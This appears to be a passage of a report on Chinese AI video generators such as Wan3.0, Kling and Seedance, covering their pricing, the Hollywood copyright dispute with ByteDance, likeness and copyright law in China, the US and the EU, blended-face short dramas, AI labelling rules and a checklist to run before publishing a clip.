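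Alibaba has competed by adding 15 seconds in HappyWan without raising the price per second. Kuaishou seems to have lowered its prices. 钛媒体 puts Kling 4.0 at just over 0.5 yuan per second at 1080p, down from 1.2 yuan for Kling 3.0, but this compares a membership price with an API price, so the real cut may be smaller. Shengshu launched Vidu Q4 at 0.09 yuan per second.

Prices this low may not last. Kuaishou's adjusted profit fell 84% in the third quarter, while its research spending rose 42%, mostly because of Kling. Computing capacity is also limited. 钛媒体 reported that HappyWan's API processes only five requests at a time, with up to 500 more in the queue. These limits matter, along with price, to a company that needs hundreds of clips by a deadline.

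Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu took part in Kling's $2.8 billion funding round in July, according to 杨宸 in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*. Alibaba therefore benefits if Kling does well, even though Alibaba sells two of Kling's closest rivals.

HappyWan arrived only four months after the Wan3.0 beta, so a buyer should be careful with long contracts and large prepaid credits. Keeping prompts, reference pictures and voice recordings outside any one company's platform makes switching easier. A set of about 20 test prompts is also worth keeping, to rerun whenever a new model comes out.

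## Celebrity faces, copyrighted characters and labels on AI video

No studio, actor or agent appears to have complained publicly about a Wan3.0 clip between the start of the beta and mid-September. The launch report by 文少 doesn't mention rights.

The clearest borrowing in the launch coverage was stylistic. On the first day of the beta, 爱范儿 used Wan3.0 to make a short anime film about a schoolgirl running to catch a last train. The prompt asked for the camera style of *Your Name*, *Suzume* and *A Place Further than the Universe*, but the story was new. Copyright generally protects particular drawings, characters and scenes, but not a way of moving the camera. A shot that reproduced a heroine from one of those works could infringe copyright.

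The lack of complaints is weak evidence that Wan3.0 avoids protected material, because the makers of short dramas rarely name the model they used. An actor who finds their likeness in a clip usually knows only who published it. Nobody seems to have published a test of Wan3.0's safeguards either, so it is unclear how often the model refuses to show a famous face or character.

Several of Alibaba's own examples use pictures, videos or voices of people as reference material. Alibaba Cloud's API reference has no rule about consent to such uploads and no statement of who is liable for the result. A customer has to look for both in the terms of service, where the important clauses cover who guarantees that uploaded material is lawful, who pays if a third party sues, and whether Alibaba may keep or reuse the files. Someone who buys access through a reseller needs to check the reseller's terms too.

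404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reported that hobbyists were making pornography with Wan2.1, an earlier model, about 24 hours after Alibaba published the weights. The article also covered a community that makes intimate videos of real people without their consent. Alibaba can't filter requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. With Wan3.0, it can refuse requests and close accounts, but that also makes it harder for the company to argue that it has no control over misuse.

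### The dispute over Seedance

ByteDance's launch of Seedance 2.0 in February 2026 was much rougher. Ruairi Robinson posted a widely shared clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt. Other users made characters from rival anime series fight each other. In Hong Kong, a clip of the actor Stephen Chow fighting Bruce Lee received more than a thousand likes. Chow's agent, Chris Chan, publicly asked whether such videos infringed copyright, according to The Standard's *Bytedance latest AI model raise copyright concerns*.

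The studios demanded that ByteDance stop training its models on their works and block users from generating clips based on them, DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported. On 20 February, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the association's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance responded to the complaints by saying that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards, Screen Daily reported.

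In March, ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to international users of its video editor, CapCut, with new restrictions. It blocked users from generating videos from pictures or footage that contained real faces and said it would stop unauthorised copies of protected characters, The Next Web reported. The complaint had listed Shrek, SpongeBob and Darth Vader among those characters. ByteDance also added visible and hidden marks to the output.

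ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August, a week before Wan3.0's formal launch. It covers Seedance and the image model Seedream in services including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* called it the first deal of its kind. MPA chairman Charles Rivkin said ByteDance had worked with the association for several months on "meaningful guardrails", as quoted in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

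The agreement seems to meet only one of the studios' two demands. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* noted that neither side has explained what the guardrails are. PetaPixel's account and TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) describe safeguards against unauthorised output but don't mention payment, an end to training on the studios' films, or a licence for users. A user who gets Seedance to generate Darth Vader still has no permission to publish the clip.

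#### How well the blocking works

PlayGround.ru, a Russian gaming site, reported that a new study found that ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use Hollywood's intellectual property. The article's headline mentions fake videos of Cruise and Pitt. The report is second-hand, so it is better evidence that the filters exist than of how often they fail.

The number of attempts matters a great deal in such a test. If a filter blocks all $n$ requests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

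$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a filter blocks all 50 prohibited requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. It takes about 300 requests, all blocked, to lower that limit to 1%. Even at 1%, a service that receives 100,000 such requests would let through 1,000. A fair test also has to include permitted requests, such as an actor asking to use their own face, because a filter that refuses everything would get a perfect score for blocking.

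There is no sign that Alibaba has made a similar agreement with the studios. ByteDance was under more pressure, since it owns the apps where the clips spread and had already received a formal complaint. Alibaba sells Wan3.0 mostly as a tool for other businesses, which publish the videos under their own names. But it also serves customers from a data centre in Virginia, and the MPA now has an agreement it can present to other Chinese developers as an example.

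### What the law covers

The Seedance dispute mixed three legal questions: whether a developer copied films to train a model, whether a clip copies a character, and whether a clip shows a real person without their consent. The answers can differ for the same video. For example, a clip of an invented woman may come from a model trained on pirated films. Training a model only on licensed films also doesn't prevent it from generating a clip of an actor who never agreed to appear.

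| Question | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on protected films | Developers must use lawful sources and respect copyright. The copyright law has no specific exception for AI training | Courts decide case by case whether training is fair use | Developers may analyse works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out |
| Output that copies a character | The owner's permission is needed unless an exception applies | The same, with fair use as the main defence | The same, with exceptions for uses such as parody and pastiche |
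| Use of a person's likeness | The Civil Code generally requires consent and extends similar protection to voices | Mainly state law, which is strongest against commercial use | National laws on portraits and personality, plus data protection law |

#### Training

Responsibility for training falls mainly on the developer. An ordinary user who generates a clip hasn't copied the training films. But a company that further trains the open Wan2.2 model on a film series becomes a developer for this purpose and needs its own legal basis.

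Outsiders can't judge Wan3.0's training because Alibaba hasn't disclosed the data. Wan2.1's data included publicly accessible material, which can include films whose owners haven't agreed to their use in training. 404 Media's *Alibaba's 'Animate Anyone' Is Trained on Scraped Videos of Famous TikTokers* reported that Alibaba researchers had used videos by well-known TikTok performers to train an older model that animates people in still pictures. That doesn't show what went into Wan3.0, but it is a reason to ask whether Alibaba used similar videos.

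In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's guidelines treat large text-to-video models as general-purpose, so these duties probably apply to Wan3.0 now that Alibaba offers it from Frankfurt.

American law is less settled. In June 2025, two federal judges ruled in favour of AI developers over training on books, although one of them held that fair use did not cover a permanent library of pirated copies. Courts may rule differently on films, because a video model's output can compete with the original more directly than a chatbot's answer competes with a novel. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Chinese video company, in an American court in September 2025.

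#### Characters

The studios blame the tool as well as its users. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk explained in *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) that they object to more than fans' edits of famous works, because the tool itself appeared able to reproduce protected material. A two-line prompt supports their argument because it is too short to describe a character's face, costume and movements. The model must have supplied most of these from what it learned in training.

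Developers can reply that a model also learns what pirates and robots look like in general, and that the user chose to ask for a particular one. This argument is stronger when a user gives Wan3.0 a picture of a protected character as a reference image, because the copying starts with the user and the model would reproduce an unknown character just as readily. A developer could still check uploads against a list of famous characters, and the March restrictions in CapCut suggest that ByteDance thought this was practical.

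Courts have already held companies responsible for what their AI services produce. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a website to pay 10,000 yuan after its image generator made pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The website had obtained the generator from another company, so businesses that build Wan3.0 into their own products could face similar claims. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. Neither ruling concerned video, and the sum in Guangzhou was small.

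A person who publishes a clip risks liability in all three jurisdictions, whether or not the developer is held liable. Using a model to make the clip is no defence to publishing a recognisable copy. Platforms that host users' videos usually have more protection from copyright claims if they remove infringing material promptly after a notice.

#### Faces and voices

The main test for likeness is whether people can recognise the person, so a generated face doesn't have to match any photograph. On 25 August, the actor Song Weilong's studio issued a statement objecting to short dramas and videos that blended his features and voice into their characters, according to 荔枝新闻's *宋威龙工作室发声抵制AI融脸* (2026). The studio cited three articles of China's Civil Code, which together prohibit using information technology to forge a person's likeness and extend the portrait rules to voices where applicable. The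 studio issued the statement a day after Wan3.0's formal launch but did not name any model in it.

*用AI融脸做短视频涨粉，会不会吃上侵权官司啊？* (新品实验室, 2026) describes a newer source of law, a September 2026 opinion in which the Supreme People's Court reportedly told courts to support claims over unauthorised digital figures that identify a particular person. The article carries a notice that AI wrote it, so anyone relying on the opinion would need to check the original text.

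In the United States, performers usually sue under state law, which can also protect them against imitations. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over an advertisement in which another singer copied her voice. An advertiser who asks Wan3.0 for a voice "like" a famous singer's takes a similar risk, even without uploading a recording.

In the EU, a recognisable face or voice is personal data, so a business needs a legal basis under data protection law to upload somebody's photograph to Wan3.0, even if nobody ever sees the resulting video. Publishing the video may also require permission under national portrait law.

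Sexual deepfakes fall under stricter rules. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of an identifiable person without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Blended faces in Chinese short dramas

In China, the argument over likeness has centred on AI-made short dramas. Some give a character a blended face (融脸), which combines features from one or more real people. In November 2026, the names of the actors Zhao Liying and Peng Yuchang trended repeatedly, Zhao's over a lawsuit and Peng's over a statement on blended faces (市象, 2026, *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战*). Yang Zi and Deng Wei had earlier protested about apparent doubles of themselves, and Dilraba Dilmurat had sued over an AI face-swap drama and won. Nothing indicates that Wan3.0 was used to make any of these videos.

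Blending actors' features makes the recognition test harder to apply. If a character has one actor's eyes and another's jaw, some viewers will see the first actor, some the second and some neither. But if viewers keep naming the same actor, that is good evidence of a likeness, however the producer created the character and even if no star's photograph was used.

Less famous people have a harder time proving that an AI video copied their face, because they may have only their own photographs to compare, while a star can point to thousands of viewers who recognised the face. 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026) reported on an actress in Beijing who said the lead in an AI drama closely matched her portrait photographs. The producers denied it and sued her.

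*当心！AI短剧可能正在“偷用”你的脸！* (孙泽蕙, 2026) investigates the trade in faces that producers take from social media. A selfie posted online can become reference material for a drama without the person's knowledge. The victim may never find out, because the people who would recognise the face may never watch the drama.

#### Why producers get lookalikes by accident

Ziming (子明), a producer, told 市象 that the team owned its scripts and had rights to the faces it used, but still often received warnings that a character resembled a star. A single frame could trigger a warning. The team then had to check and regenerate the shot, which used computing power and staff time.

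A rough calculation shows why this would happen often even with a good filter. A 90-minute drama needs 180 clips of 30 seconds. If each has a 2% chance of triggering a warning, the chance of at least one warning is

$$1 - 0.98^{180} = 97\%$$

and the producer should expect three or four. The 2% is only an assumption, and warnings about the same character will tend to come together.

The usual answer is for producers to choose clearer reference material. Ziming's team began buying licensed faces of ordinary people and basing its characters on them. Warnings became much less frequent but still occurred, especially during complicated movements. The more varied faces that Alibaba promised for Wan3.0 could also help, but nobody appears to have tested whether it produces fewer accidental lookalikes than its rivals.

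#### What the platforms do

Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, dealt with 43,992 works over suspected likeness problems between April and October, 市象 reported. The total includes works that the app took down, stopped before release or had the producers correct, although the article's headline describes more than 40,000 as taken down. In August, Hongguo added a free tool that lets producers check their material in advance, and by late November it had stopped more than 90,000 items.

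These numbers don't separate works that contained a stolen face from those with a chance resemblance, so they show the scale of Hongguo's effort better than its accuracy. On 17 November, Hongguo announced a further campaign covering its own reviews, checks during production and complaints.

#### The market in licensed faces

Producers can now buy the right to use a stranger's face for as little as 50 yuan, according to *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing newspaper 新京报. It also found an offer of 100 yuan in chat groups for people in the film business, and minors' faces on sale. Ziming put the price for ordinary people higher, at a few hundred to about 1,000 yuan per person for one drama.

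Even at the higher price of 1,000 yuan each, licences for four leads would add only 8% to 13% to the budget of a lifelike AI drama of above-average quality, which Ziming puts at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan. At Wan3.0's list price, 1,000 yuan buys about 28 clips of 30 seconds at 1080p, so a licence pays for itself if it prevents that many rejected clips, before counting any legal costs.

A cheap licence to use someone's face can be worth very little, because the seller may not be the person pictured, or may have agreed to one drama and later find their face in a medicine advertisement. A child can't give valid consent alone, so the producer needs consent from a parent or guardian. A careful producer would avoid children's faces from an open marketplace.

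市象 reported that some buyers look for an ordinary person who resembles a star, hoping that a licence from that person will protect them. The licence gives them only the lookalike's permission, so the star may still have a claim if the drama's costumes, title or advertising lead viewers to think of the star. However, a rule that banned every resemblance would stop some people from selling the use of their own face.

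Chinese scholars disagree about how the law should adapt. In 南方都市报's *明星频繁“被AI撞脸”，学界建议* (2026), some argue that rules made for fixed portraits can't carry over to AI unchanged. Others say lawmakers should first work out who creates the value in a digital likeness, then decide how to divide the income and what rights people need. That approach suits actors who want to license their faces, but it offers less to someone who doesn't want to appear in an AI drama at any price. Consent therefore has to come before deciding how to divide the money.

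### Visible and hidden labels

The two main kinds of label on AI video are visible ones, which tell viewers that a video came from AI, and hidden ones, which let platforms recognise it automatically. Neither replaces permission, so an unauthorised clip of an actor remains unauthorised even when labelled.

Wan3.0's API adds a visible watermark only if the user sets `watermark` to true. Alibaba Cloud's API reference does not mention hidden marks, so it is unclear whether the files contain any.

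| Rule | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark | The AI service adds it to the file's metadata | The AI provider makes the output detectable by machines |
| Visible notice | The AI service adds it, and users who post the video declare that AI made it | The business or public body that uses the AI discloses deepfakes |
| Main flexibility | A service may leave out the visible label at the user's request, under conditions | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |

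#### China

China's labelling measures require a clear notice at the start of an AI-generated video and near the player. Under the accompanying national standard, the lettering must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, which is 54 pixels at 1080p, and must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

A service may supply a video without the visible label if the user asks for one. It must first make the user's own labelling duty clear in the user agreement, and it must keep a record for at least six months. This is probably why Alibaba can offer the switch, though leaving it at its default may not count as asking. Either way, a business in China has to declare the video as AI-generated when it posts it.

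Even when the exception applies, services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-made and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms look for this information and show their own notice when they find it. Nobody may maliciously remove or falsify the labels.

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system, here Alibaba, to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Switching off the visible watermark doesn't by itself break this rule, so the hidden mark, which is undocumented, matters more for Alibaba. The extra time that EU lawmakers considered for older systems wouldn't help, because Wan3.0 opened to the public four days after the rules began to apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

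The business that uses Wan3.0 has to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, so the rule covers more than celebrity faces. Runware's film of a couple walking under the Eiffel Tower could count because it realistically shows an existing place, but Alibaba's clip of a plush spaceship with a rabbit on board would not.

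An obviously fictional film still needs a disclosure, but the disclosure can take a form that doesn't spoil the work, such as a line in the opening credits. People who use the model for purely personal purposes don't have to make a disclosure.

#### Checking a file for hidden marks

A user can look for metadata before and after editing. On a computer with the free program ExifTool, this command prints what the file contains:

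```
exiftool -a -G1 clip.mp4
```

In the Chinese standard, the relevant field is called `AIGC`. Some companies instead use C2PA, a signed record of a file's origin and edits that free websites can display. A file with neither may still be labeled, because a company can also hide a watermark in the picture itself that only its own software detects.

Many editing programs and social media sites drop metadata when they write a new file, often without the user noticing. Someone who joins Wan3.0 clips and adds music should therefore check the finished film for metadata, not just the original clips. A watermark in the picture usually survives better, but cropping or heavy compression can damage it. The European Commission's first draft of a code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, recommended combining several methods for this reason.

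### Before publishing a clip

Most of these checks take a few minutes, and it is much easier to do them before the video has an audience.

1. **Get permission for everyone in the reference material.** It should be in writing and name AI generation, the project, the countries, the length of time and whether the buyer may change the person's words or actions. Voices need permission as well as faces. For a child, it has to come from a parent or guardian.

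2. **Ask people whom the characters remind them of.** Show stills from several shots to a few people who haven't seen the prompt. If two of them independently name the same actor, change the face. It helps to include someone from the country where the video will run, since a Chinese television star may mean nothing to a viewer in London.

3. **Look for characters, logos and artworks in the background.** The model can add a familiar toy to a child's bedroom without anyone asking for it. Wan3.0 also generates music, so it is worth running the soundtrack through a song-recognition app.

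4. **Save the evidence on the same day.** Keep the prompt, the reference files, the settings, the seed, the task number, the original video and the licences, and download the video before Alibaba's link expires. 新品实验室 described a Beijing case in which the producers said a likeness was a coincidence but couldn't reproduce the generation or supply the prompts, and lost. The AI-written article is a poor authority for the case, but the advice is sound. A saved seed may not be enough to reproduce a Wan3.0 video. For a sensitive project, turning `prompt_extend` off at least keeps the full prompt on record.

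5. **Label the finished version.** Turn on the watermark or add a notice in an editing program, and use the platform's own AI declaration when uploading. Then check the metadata of the exported file.

6. **Read the contract that applies.** For a paid campaign, find out whether Alibaba or the reseller will cover any legal claims and whether the client has forbidden AI-generated people. If a real person's likeness or a known character is central to the video, ask a lawyer in each main country before release.
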